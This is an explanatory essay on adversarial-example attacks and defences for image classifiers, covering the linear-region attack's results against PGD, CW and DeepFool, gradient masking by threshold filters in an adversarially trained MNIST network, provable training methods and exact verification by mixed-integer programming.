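The attack is gradient-free only in the narrow sense that it doesn't descend the gradient of a loss. The term fits the 2019 version less well, because its solver uses gradient ascent on the dual function, which the 2018 program did not do. The statement in the code's documentation that the attack works "without doing gradient descent" is therefore accurate only if read loosely.

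The solver's gradient steps avoid the weaknesses of PGD's because the dual function has no local peaks and the user doesn't have to choose a step size. Croce and colleagues describe not having to choose a step size as the practical benefit of being gradient-free. But FAB has the same benefit, and Croce and Hein describe it as using the gradients of score differences.

Most researchers use "gradient-free" differently. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye, Rauber and colleagues list SPSA and two similar methods as gradient-free attacks. All three estimate slopes from the network's outputs alone, so they can attack a network whose weights are secret. The linear-region attack can't, because it is a white-box attack, which requires full access to the network. Croce and colleagues gave the journal version both "gradient-free attacks" and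 "white-box attacks" as keywords.

Carlini and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a test for gradient masking. An attack that uses only the model's outputs has less information than PGD, so if it does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The linear-region attack has at least as much information as PGD, so a better result shows that PGD missed adversarial examples but doesn't necessarily indicate gradient masking. The reason may be as simple as a bad step size or too few restarts.

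The attack also does not overcome every kind of masking. It can handle units that are off and very large scores, but a defence that rounds pixel values would stop it. Automatic differentiation gives rounding a slope of zero, so the matrix $A$ would be all zeros and the solver could not use it to find a direction. An attack that only compares outputs might still succeed. An evaluator who used this attack as the only gradient-free test because of its name could miss the defences that such a test should catch.

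So the name is misleading, even though the papers explain what it means. The later names are better. The method is called the Linear Region attack in the code, and Croce and Hein call it the Linear Region l2-Attack in their paper on FAB, where they count it among the white-box attacks.

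## What did the scaled attack show about networks thought to be robust?

With the faster version, Croce and colleagues could attack ordinary convolutional image classifiers and compare the results with PGD, CW and DeepFool. For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, they used one network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training on l2 perturbations and one with adversarial training on l-infinity perturbations. Every attack used the l2 norm, so the l-infinity-trained networks faced a kind of perturbation their training hadn't covered.

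The ordinary and l-infinity-trained MNIST networks came from a public challenge in which Mądry's group invited others to attack its models. These networks have two convolutional layers with max-pooling and two fully connected layers. The traffic-sign networks are similar, while the CIFAR-10 networks have eight convolutional layers and more than 375,000 units.

PGD took 40 steps of size $\epsilon/4$, either from one starting point or from 10,000 random ones. The steps from each starting point total $10\epsilon$, enough to cross the allowed ball five times. CW ran with 40 binary search steps and either 10,000 or 100,000 iterations. Each attack ran on the first 500 test images, skipping any the network already misclassified. Croce and colleagues computed robust accuracy at five values of $\epsilon$ for each network, which gives 15 results per data set. Each image counts for 0.2 percentage points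 of robust accuracy.

### The l-infinity-trained MNIST network

The largest differences were on the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.4%. The table shows its robust accuracy under each attack.

| l2 limit $\epsilon$ | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | CW, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Linear-region attack |
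|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

A change of length 2.0 is enough to turn four pixels completely from black to white. At that size, 268 of the 500 images survived PGD with 10,000 restarts, and only 16 survived the linear-region attack. So PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 252 images, and CW and DeepFool missed even more.

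The errors were large enough to rank the networks' robustness in the wrong order. At $\epsilon = 2.5$, CW left the l-infinity-trained network with 53.8% accuracy and the l2-trained one with 46.4%, which made the first look more robust. DeepFool and a single run of PGD gave the same order. The linear-region attack left the two networks with 0.4% and 41.6% respectively. Of the established attacks, only PGD with 10,000 restarts gave the correct order.

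Croce and colleagues conclude that the l-infinity-trained network is only slightly less vulnerable to l2 attacks than the ordinary one. That is fair at $\epsilon = 2.0$, where their robust accuracies were 3.2% and 0.2%. At $\epsilon = 1.0$ the difference was considerable, with 73.6% and 47.4%, although both figures are only upper bounds.

Mądry and colleagues had claimed that their training method gave robustness to l-infinity perturbations, and the result doesn't contradict that. Croce and Hein later attacked the same network in that norm, and with perturbations limited to 0.3, their strongest attack still left 87.2% accuracy.

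The network's weakness under l2 was already partly known. Schott and colleagues had tested it with eleven attacks of different kinds, keeping the best result for each image, and had reduced its robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 1.5$ to 35%. The linear-region attack reduced it to 25.8%, which is about 9 points lower than that combined result and 49 points lower than PGD alone. Beating eleven combined attacks with a single one is impressive, but the much larger gap exists only relative to the three attacks in the comparison.

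On the other two MNIST networks, the attacks performed similarly. The linear-region attack's largest gain on the ordinary network was one point. On the l2-trained network, PGD with 10,000 restarts was often better. At $\epsilon = 2.5$ it reduced accuracy to 36.6%, while the linear-region attack reduced it to 41.6%. This was the linear-region attack's worst result in the main comparison. Croce and colleagues had trained that network against PGD in the same norm, so one might have expected it to resist PGD best.

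### Smaller gains on traffic signs and almost none on CIFAR-10

For each setting, Croce and colleagues took the lowest robust accuracy that any attack reached and measured how far above it each attack ended. The next table gives each attack's average and largest gap over all the networks, in percentage points.

| Data set | PGD, 10,000 restarts: average | largest | CW, 100,000 iterations: average | largest | Linear-region attack: average | largest |
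|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Traffic signs | 2.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the table, the linear-region attack is never more than 5 points behind the best of the group, and Croce and colleagues recommend it for this consistency. But all the attacks may have missed adversarial examples on the same image, so the linear-region attack's true error could be more than 5 points.

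On traffic signs, the linear-region attack reached the lowest accuracy in all 15 settings, though PGD matched it in four. The largest gain was 4.2 points, on the l-infinity-trained network at $\epsilon = 1.25$, where CW left 11.4% accuracy and the linear-region attack left 7.2%. The next largest was 3.6 points, on the ordinary network, and the other nine were all below 2. These gains are consistent but hardly change how robust the networks appear.

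On CIFAR-10, CW was slightly better on average. The linear-region attack was behind the best result in 11 of the 15 settings, by at most 1.4 points. It beat both PGD and CW in only one setting, by 0.4 points, or two images, so adding it to those two attacks would have told an evaluator almost nothing new.

On the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.75 to 1.25 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 36.8% to 32.4%, even with 10,000 restarts. Athalye and colleagues listed an attack that hardly improves as $\epsilon$ grows as one of their warning signs, so someone who had run only PGD would have had reason to doubt the result. CW showed that PGD was overestimating the network's robustness, as accuracy under CW fell from 33.2% to 12.0% over the same range.

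Croce and colleagues suggest that the attacks agree more closely on CIFAR-10 because those networks are less robust, so even weak attacks can find adversarial examples close to the best ones. This fits the measured accuracies. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network had about 55% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.15$, while the MNIST network still had 47% at 1.0. But CIFAR-10 wasn't easy for every attack, since PGD did poorly at the larger limits.

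### Networks with a proof of robustness

Adversarial training provides no proof that a network is robust. Croce and colleagues also attacked eight networks, four for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10, trained with methods designed to make such proofs possible. The methods were KW and MMR, each in an l2 and an l-infinity version.

KW is the method of Wong and Kolter (2018), from *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It starts from bounds on the value entering each ReLU when the image may change by up to $\epsilon$. If the bounds show that a unit stays on or stays off, its output is an affine function and needs no approximation. If the value could have either sign, the method allows a range of outputs that includes the true one. For example, for an input $t$ between $-1$ and 1, it allows every output between $\max(0,t)$ and $(t+1)/2$. At $t=0$,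 where the true output is 0, it allows anything from 0 to 0.5.

The allowed outputs form a convex set, so finding the lowest possible margin over a wrong class becomes a linear program. Wong and Kolter use the program's dual to get a lower bound on the margin from one backward pass through a slightly modified network, which avoids solving the program exactly. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation within $\epsilon$ can change the decision. An image with a negative bound may still be robust, because the calculation includes outputs that no real image could produce. Training then minimises the worst loss over the enlarged set.

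*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) introduced the maximum margin regulariser (MMR). Let $d_B$ be the distance from an image to the border of its linear region, and $d_D$ the distance to the nearest decision boundary according to that region's affine formula. No adversarial example can be closer than the smaller of the two. If $d_D$ is smaller and pixel limits have no effect, $d_D$ is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, $d_B$ is 0.5 and $d_D$ is 5, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5, while the nearest adversarial example is 0.83 away.

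MMR training adds the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\right) + \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\right)$$

for each training image, where $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the distances it aims for. For an image that the network gets wrong, $d_D$ counts as negative, which makes the penalty larger. The result is a network with larger linear regions around the training images as well as a more distant decision boundary. The networks in the 2019 comparison combined this penalty with adversarial training.

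The next table covers the four MNIST networks. The third column gives the share of test images proven robust to perturbations of the size in the second column, according to the MMR paper. The last two columns give robust accuracy under attack at an l2 distance of 2.0, where the best rival attack was always PGD with 10,000 restarts.

| Training | Size the proofs cover | Share of images with a proof | Best rival, l2 limit 2.0 | Linear-region attack, l2 limit 2.0 |
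|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR, l-infinity | l-infinity 0.1 | 96.4% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| KW, l-infinity | l-infinity 0.1 | 95.6% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| MMR, l2 | l2 0.3 | 90.3% | 27.0% | 23.8% |
| KW, l2 | l2 0.3 | 94.0% | 36.6% | 29.8% |

The gap on the l-infinity MMR network was 22.2 points at $\epsilon = 2.0$ and 17.8 at $\epsilon = 1.5$. On the l-infinity KW network, the largest gap was 12.2 points, at $\epsilon = 1.5$. The linear-region attack did worse only on that same network at $\epsilon = 3.0$, where it failed on one image and PGD succeeded on all of them. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, the attack never did worse, but its largest gain was 2.4 points.

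These results don't contradict any proof. The l2 proofs cover changes up to 0.3, and the smallest limit Croce and colleagues set on MNIST was 1.0. They chose larger limits because proofs and attacks already agreed closely at the sizes used in training, which left little to discover there.

For the l-infinity networks, a proof at l-infinity 0.1 rules out any adversarial example that changes no pixel by more than 0.1. A change of l2 length 2.0 can stay within that limit only if it affects at least 400 of the 784 pixels, so the proof doesn't rule out a change of the same length concentrated on fewer pixels. On any image with a proof, an adversarial example from this experiment must therefore change at least one pixel by more than 0.1. The largest l2 distance that such a proof covers completely is 0.1, a twentieth of the distance in the table.

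The attack shows that these training methods provided less robustness to perturbations well beyond the proven size than the other attacks might suggest. On the l-infinity MMR network, more than four-fifths of the images that seemed robust at $\epsilon = 2.0$ were not.

The attack beat the others more often on these eight networks than on the adversarially trained ones. Large linear regions may be part of the reason, since each convex problem then covers more of the space around an image. MMR is designed to produce such regions, and KW may do so too, because its bounds add no overestimate for a unit that can't switch within $\epsilon$. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the largest gain was on a network trained with neither method.

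### Was the comparison fair?

The linear-region attack used more computing time than the other attacks. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it took 150 hours to attack 500 images on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. CW with 100,000 iterations took 55 hours, and DeepFool took less than a minute. PGD with 10,000 restarts took about 18 hours for one value of $\epsilon$, so all five values would take about 90 hours.

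On CIFAR-10 this extra time was mostly wasted, because CW did slightly better in about a third of it. On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, more iterations would not have let CW catch up, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered the accuracy at $\epsilon = 2.0$ only from 65.2% to 64.4%. However, Croce and colleagues mention no restarts for CW, although Carlini and Wagner had proposed them. PGD did benefit from restarts on this network, so a still longer PGD run might have found more adversarial examples.

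PGD also used the same relative step size throughout, and the logit-pairing study had shown that a poor step size can badly weaken it. Croce and Hein checked this in their paper on FAB by trying six step sizes between $\epsilon/75$ and $\epsilon$ on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For l2 attacks, $\epsilon/4$ was the best or close to the best on every network. They then ran PGD with that step size on the l-infinity-trained MNIST network for 150 steps instead of 40, with 100 restarts. At $\epsilon = 2.0$, PGD left 57.8% accuracy, CW left 64.4%, and the linear-region attack again left 3.2%. Neither the step size nor the short runs can explain a gap this large.

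The linear-region attack had some tuning of its own, but its final results hardly depended on the sampling settings, so the tuning probably gave it only a small advantage.

The sample of 500 images is small, but all the attacks ran on the same images, so the 4.2-point gain on traffic signs means that CW missed adversarial examples for at least 21 of them. The gap over the whole test set is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 6 points, or a little outside that range. The 50-point gap on MNIST is far too large to be due to chance in which images were sampled.

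A more serious problem is that the averages depend heavily on one network. The largest gap for every established attack, from 50 points for PGD with 10,000 restarts to 90 for DeepFool, comes from the l-infinity-trained MNIST network. Without that network, PGD with 10,000 restarts averages 0.7 points above the best result on MNIST and the linear-region attack averages 0.8, which is effectively a tie.

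Croce and Hein's later tests gave a similar result. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, average robust accuracy was 37.0% under the linear-region attack and 45.1% under CW. Most of this gap came from the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, without which the averages were 40.3% and 40.9%. The finding still matters, because an evaluator can't know in advance which networks will defeat an attack, but the average gap is a poor guide to what would happen on a typical network.

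Two of the three people behind the 2019 comparison also ran the later tests, so neither is independent of the attack's inventors.

### The network with 2.9 million units

The largest test used two residual networks for CIFAR-10 from another of the Mądry group's public challenges. One was trained normally and the other was trained adversarially with l-infinity perturbations. Both used the altered image normalisation described earlier.

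This experiment used only 100 test images, so each image accounts for one percentage point. It also used 1,000 PGD restarts instead of 10,000, which would have taken too long.

| Training | l2 limit $\epsilon$ | PGD, 1,000 restarts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 78% | 78% |
| Ordinary | 0.075 | 61% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 43% | 44% |
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 18% | 18% |
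| Ordinary | 0.2 | 8% | 7% |
| l-infinity | 0.25 | 72% | 71% |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 53% | 54% |
| l-infinity | 0.75 | 36% | 37% |
| l-infinity | 1.0 | 23% | 22% |
| l-infinity | 1.25 | 15% | 12% |

The linear-region attack beat PGD in five settings, lost in three and tied in two. The largest difference was three images, at $\epsilon = 1.25$ on the adversarially trained network, and every other difference was a single image. DeepFool was much weaker than both, leaving 37% accuracy where the linear-region attack left 12%.

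CW is missing from the table because, with its default settings, it "fails to provide meaningful results". This is a pity, since CW was the strongest attack on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks and the most likely to have done better here. Croce and colleagues don't report trying other settings.

The two claims in the paper's title, that the attack was scaled up and that it reveals overestimated robustness, are both true, but the evidence for them comes from different networks. The attack ran on residual networks with millions of units and found no serious overestimate there. The serious overestimates were in much smaller networks. Across all 19 networks in the paper, the linear-region attack beat the best established attack by more than 5 points on only four, all of which classify MNIST digits. Three of those four had l-infinity training.

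PGD and the linear-region attack search in very different ways, yet they gave almost the same robust accuracy on the residual networks at every $\epsilon$. This is still some reassurance about PGD, because if it had been missing many adversarial examples, the linear-region attack would probably have found some of them. But both attacks may have missed the same ones, so the agreement isn't proof.

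## Why was the overestimate largest on networks trained for a different norm?

The gap of about 50 percentage points came from an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against l-infinity changes and that Croce and colleagues attacked with l2 changes. The mismatch between the norms doesn't seem enough to explain the gap, because the CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity training had the same mismatch, and there the linear-region attack didn't beat the best established attack at any of the five limits. The difference probably comes from something the MNIST network learned to do with single pixels.

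### Filters that ignore faint pixels

The first convolutional layer of this MNIST network has 32 filters, each a small set of weights. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of them, each with a single non-zero weight. Each output of such a filter depends on only one pixel, so the filter can't detect an edge or a curve. It multiplies the pixel's value by a constant, subtracts another constant and applies the ReLU, so the output is zero unless the pixel's value exceeds a threshold.

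Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate formulas for the network that Croce and colleagues later attacked. For a pixel with value $x$, the three filters output

$$0.6\max(0,\ x-0.3), \qquad 1.34\max(0,\ x-0.3), \qquad 0.86\max(0,\ x-0.7).$$

The threshold of 0.3 is also the l-infinity limit used in training. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white. If an attacker can raise a black pixel by at most 0.3, the outputs of all three filters stay at zero and the change has almost no effect. The other 29 filters have very small weights and pass on only a faint signal. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also concluded that the network's whole first layer only scales and thresholds.

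These filters emerged from adversarial training rather than being designed. Mądry and colleagues found them in both of the adversarially trained networks they examined. When they built the filters and some other learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded against it on every test image.

Thresholding can still account for much of the l-infinity robustness. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Under their attacks, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 88% for the adversarially trained one.

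### Why the gradient doesn't help an l2 attack

A good l2 attack on this network makes large changes to a few pixels, because an l2 limit lets it push them well past the threshold. Suppose the limit is 2.0. Spreading the change evenly over all 784 pixels raises each by only 0.07, and the three filters output nothing for the black ones. Raising 11 black pixels to 0.6 changes the image by the same l2 distance, but the strongest filter then outputs about 0.4 at each of them. If all background pixels mattered equally, this would be close to the best attack within the limit.

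The attacker has to choose those pixels, but the gradient contains almost no information about which ones. At a black pixel all three filters are off, so they pass back a gradient of exactly zero, as the $x_2$ unit did in the two-unit network. PGD, CW and DeepFool can use only the pixels of the digit's strokes and the weak signal from the other 29 filters.

Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images on a network they had trained against l-infinity perturbations. Each plot covered the plane spanned by two perturbations, one from PGD and one from an attack that doesn't use gradients. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack's perturbation, which succeeded, was perpendicular to PGD's.

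Attacks in the l-infinity norm avoid this problem. Within the training limit of 0.3, a black pixel never rises above 0.3 and a white one never falls below 0.7, so the three filters never switch on or off at those pixels. Tramèr and Boneh describe the resulting loss as flat but smooth, which PGD can handle.

Li and colleagues had earlier offered a simpler explanation, that adversarial training makes gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh object that this doesn't explain why gradient-based attacks seem to work so well in the l-infinity norm. The threshold explanation accounts for both results.

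### What attacks without gradients found

If the thresholds hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, an attack that doesn't use gradients should do better. Schott and colleagues had already tested this on the same network in 2018. Their most successful attack was the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified.

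The table gives robust accuracy at an l2 distance of 1.5 for some of their attacks.

| Attack | Information used | Ordinary network | l-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | decisions | 21% | 37% |
| Pointwise Attack | decisions | 91% | 71% |
| DeepFool | gradients | 18% | 91% |
| PGD | gradients | 13% | 88% |
| PGD with estimated slopes | outputs | 37% | 88% |
| Best attack for each image | | 8% | 35% |

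PGD and DeepFool beat the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network but were more than 50 points behind it on the l-infinity-trained network. This reversal is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

The combined result of 35% is only two points below the Boundary Attack's result alone, so the other attacks contributed very little. Croce and colleagues describe the 35% as the best of 11 attacks, but it comes from ten. Schott and colleagues list 11 for the l2 norm, but they designed one for their own model and give no result for it on this network. The linear-region attack alone gave 25.8%. The two teams may have used different test images, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

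Estimating slopes by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the network's output changes didn't help. If the change is too small to take a black pixel past 0.3, the three filters still output zero. The loss really is flat there, so calculating its slope more accurately can't solve the problem.

Schott and colleagues also counted how many pixels an attacker has to change, with no limit on the size of each change. For the median image, their attack needed only four pixels on the l-infinity-trained network and nine on the ordinary one. We would expect this if the training had protected the network against faint changes to many pixels but left it exposed to large changes to a few.

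Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison on networks they had trained with the same architecture. They attacked 1,000 images with l2 changes of up to 2.0, running PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts.

| Norm used in training | PGD | CW | Boundary Attack | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| l-infinity | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| l2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
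| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Under PGD or CW, the l-infinity-trained network looks more robust to l2 changes than the network trained against such changes. With the Boundary Attack included, it is barely more robust than the ordinary network. Masking on this kind of network is therefore not limited to the one that Mądry's group released. In the l-infinity norm, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, leaving the l-infinity-trained network with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a decision-based attack.

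The last row is more worrying for adversarial training. That network's training included l2 perturbations from PGD, yet PGD still overestimated its l2 robustness by almost 20 points. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network had learned thresholds to resist the l-infinity attacks, and that these thresholds also kept PGD from finding l2 adversarial examples. So training against PGD can reduce the training loss by masking gradients.

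The network trained only on l2 changes seems to have avoided this by luck. The l-infinity-trained network had a lower loss under l2 PGD, so learning thresholds would have satisfied the l2 training objective better. Training instead found a solution that had a higher loss but was actually much more robust.

### Masking or too little search?

At an l2 limit of 3.0, one run of PGD left 65.8% accuracy (329 of the 500 images), 10,000 restarts left 6.4% (32 images), and the linear-region attack left 0%. Restarts therefore removed nine-tenths of the overestimate using the same gradients, which seems at first to count against masking, but they helped much less at smaller limits.

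The next table uses the linear-region attack's result as the reference. The last column estimates how many background pixels exceed 0.3 at a random starting point, assuming the image has 600 black background pixels and starting points are drawn uniformly from the l2 ball.

| l2 limit | Gap after one PGD run (points) | Removed by restarts | Still left | Black pixels above 0.3 at a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
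| 1.0 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 14.2 | practically none |
| 1.5 | 62.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 0.000006 |
| 2.0 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 50.4 | 0.008 |
| 2.5 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 24.4 | 0.23 |
| 3.0 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

At a limit of 3.0, a typical starting point has one or two background pixels above the threshold. The filters are on at those pixels, so PGD gets a useful gradient there, and 10,000 restarts try thousands of different combinations. At a limit of 2.0, only about one starting point in 125 has any background pixel above the threshold. The benefit of restarts grows with the limit roughly as the threshold explanation predicts.

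The match isn't perfect, because restarts also lowered accuracy by 13.8 points at 1.5, where random starts almost never cross a threshold. PGD's own steps may have pushed some pixels across, or different starts may have led it to different pixels in the strokes. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from ordinary search, which any network might require. On the ordinary and l2-trained MNIST networks, restarts never lowered accuracy by more than 10.2 points.

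If we take 10 points as the normal benefit of restarts, the gap of 65.8 points at a limit of 3.0 divides into three parts. About 10 points came from too little ordinary search, about 49 from masking that 10,000 restarts could overcome, and 6 from adversarial examples that PGD still missed. This division is crude because masking is also why the search needs so much computation. When an attack needs 400,000 gradient steps per image to get close to the right answer, masking is a problem in practice, even if an evaluator with unlimited computing time might attribute the whole gap to too little search.

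The CW results show that the starting point matters more than the length of the search. At the same limit, CW still left 46.8% accuracy after 100,000 iterations. Every run, however long, begins at the original image, where the three filters are off across the background.

The linear-region attack starts from training images of other classes. Their strokes cross areas that are black in the original image, so the filters there are already on and the attack's affine formula includes their effect. The attack then moves back towards the original image, keeping only the changes it needs. The Boundary Attack also starts from a misclassified image, but it uses no derivatives. Starting on the far side of the decision boundary may therefore explain much of the success of both attacks. Running CW from the same training images would have shown how much the convex solver added, but Croce and colleagues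 didn't do this.

### Why CIFAR-10 networks were different

Few pixels in MNIST images have values between black and white, so a threshold can remove the attacker's changes while losing little information about the digit. The pixels of a colour photograph take values across the whole range. The l-infinity training on CIFAR-10 used a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, and no single threshold could remove changes that small at every brightness.

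Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results agree with this, although they are for l1 changes rather than l2. Gradients were clearly useful on their l-infinity-trained network, where two gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 19.4% and 17.6%, while the decision-based attack reduced it only to 52.7%.

In the 2019 comparison, PGD overestimated the robustness of the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network by 20.4 points at an l2 limit of 1.25. But it also overestimated the robustness of the l2-trained network by 18.8 points at the same limit, so the mismatch between the norms can't be the main cause. CW avoided the error on both networks.

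This explanation can also be checked against the other l-infinity-trained MNIST networks. The KW network, whose training was designed to make proofs of robustness possible, had a training limit of 0.1. If it learned thresholds near 0.1, a random start at an l2 limit of 2.0 would put almost 50 background pixels above them, so PGD should do well and CW badly. As expected, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 17.6% accuracy, close to the linear-region attack's 14.8%, while CW left 66.2%. The l-infinity MMR network fits the explanation less well, because CW beat PGD on it at a limit of 3.0. Croce and colleagues don't describe the filters of either network, so the thresholds in this calculation are a guess.

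The link between threshold filters and gradient masking is also uncertain. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that MNIST networks with these filters are often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but that the number of filters has no consistent relation to gradient masking. Changing the relative step sizes of the attacks used in training could reduce the number of filters, and this also improved accuracy against decision-based attacks. The later layers presumably determine how much a threshold matters, so counting filters is a poor test for masking.

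### Whose claim did the attack overturn?

The linear-region attack made only l2 changes, so it couldn't test the main claim of Mądry and colleagues, that the network resists l-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues made a secondary claim that the MNIST network "retains significant resistance" to l2 changes and has quite good accuracy even at a limit of 4.5. Their only evidence was a plot of accuracy under PGD. They added that changes of this size could confuse a person, which made the network look about as robust as anyone could reasonably ask. The claim was badly wrong, since the linear-region attack found an adversarial example within 3.0 for each of the 500 images. In a later revision, they added a decision-based attack to the plot and wrote in the caption that PGD "significantly overestimates the robustness of the model", potentially because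 the learned threshold filters mask the loss gradients.

Schott and colleagues had refuted the claim a year before the linear-region attack did. They pointed out that the original PGD plot implied a median l2 distance above 5, while the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4. They also said that the network "overfits" on the l-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this kind of criticism somewhat unfair, because the network has the kind of robustness it was trained for. Under Schott and colleagues' l-infinity attacks, it kept 88% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3, close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

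## How much do attacks still miss when an exact method can check them?

For the networks with threshold filters, we know PGD's error only by comparison with other attacks, which may also have missed adversarial examples. A complete verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists for any image on which it finishes. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST classifiers and compared it with PGD's estimate. The same method supplied the optima for Croce and Hein's 50-image comparison in 2018.

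### One binary variable for each undecided unit

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use these variables to record which hidden units are on.

Let $t$ be the value entering a ReLU and $y = \max(0,t)$ its output, and suppose that $t$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every image within the allowed distance. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on and $y = t$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and $y = 0$. Only when $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive does the program need a variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

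$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le t - l(1-a).$$

When $a = 0$, the conditions require $y = 0$ and $t \le 0$. When $a = 1$, they require $y = t$ and $t \ge 0$. They therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The program also requires the image to be valid and within $\epsilon$ of the original, and some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the image is robust. The solver can also find the smallest adversarial perturbation by minimising the size of the change. For the l-infinity norm, everything apart from the binary variables is linear, while the l2 norm makes the objective quadratic.

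In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the $x_1$ unit stays on for any l-infinity limit up to 2. The $x_2$ unit receives $x_2 - 0.5$. With a limit of 0.4, this value is at most $-0.1$, so the unit is always off and the program needs no binary variable. With a limit of 0.7, it ranges from $-1.2$ to 0.2, so the program needs one binary variable, $a$. The margin is then at least 0.86 for $a = 0$ and at least 0.26 for $a = 1$, so the input is provably robust at this limit. With a limit of 0.8, the case $a = 1$ contains the point $(0.8,\ 0.8)$, where the margin is $-0.06$.

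Fixing every binary variable selects one activation pattern and leaves the convex problem for a single linear region. The solver seldom needs to fix them all. It first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that allows the same extra outputs as Wong and Kolter's proofs. If this looser problem has no solution, the solver rules out every region at once. Otherwise it chooses an undecided unit, sets its $a$ to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and repeats the test in each. A branch with ten fixed units still covers all the regions that share those ten states.

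Random sampling offers no such shortcut. If rLR-QP finds nothing within the limit, an evaluator can't tell a robust image from an unlucky search.

### Why the search is often short

The number of branches can still double with each undecided unit, so the method depends on having few undecided units. One MNIST network, which Wong and Kolter trained with their provable method (KW) for an l-infinity limit of 0.1, has 4,804 ReLUs. At that limit, an average of 121 were undecided. That still allows about $10^{36}$ patterns, but for more than 95% of the test images the solver didn't need to branch, and on the hardest image it explored 1,387 branches. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

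A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A network with the same architecture but trained with PGD had an average of 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds per image. The verifier could also rule out fewer wrong classes in advance, about three of the nine compared with between six and seven for the KW network.

Much of the speed comes from the bounds $l$ and $u$. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which carries the possible range of each value forward through the layers. They then solve linear programs to tighten the bounds, but only for units whose sign is still unclear. The average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only those within $\epsilon$, and to more than an hour when they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a symmetric range. These large differences support Croce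 and Hein's warning about the speed of their own version.

### PGD compared with the exact answer

On the KW network with 4,804 units, the exact adversarial error at an l-infinity limit of 0.1 was 4.38% (a robust accuracy of 95.62%). This was the first exact adversarial error computed for an MNIST classifier. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 189 unaltered, and the verifier found adversarial examples for another 249. PGD found adversarial examples for 222 of those 249 and missed the other 27.

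The table lists the five cases in which the verifier reached a definite answer for every test image. The last column counts only vulnerable images, which the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change within the limit.

| MNIST network | l-infinity limit | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
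| KW, convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
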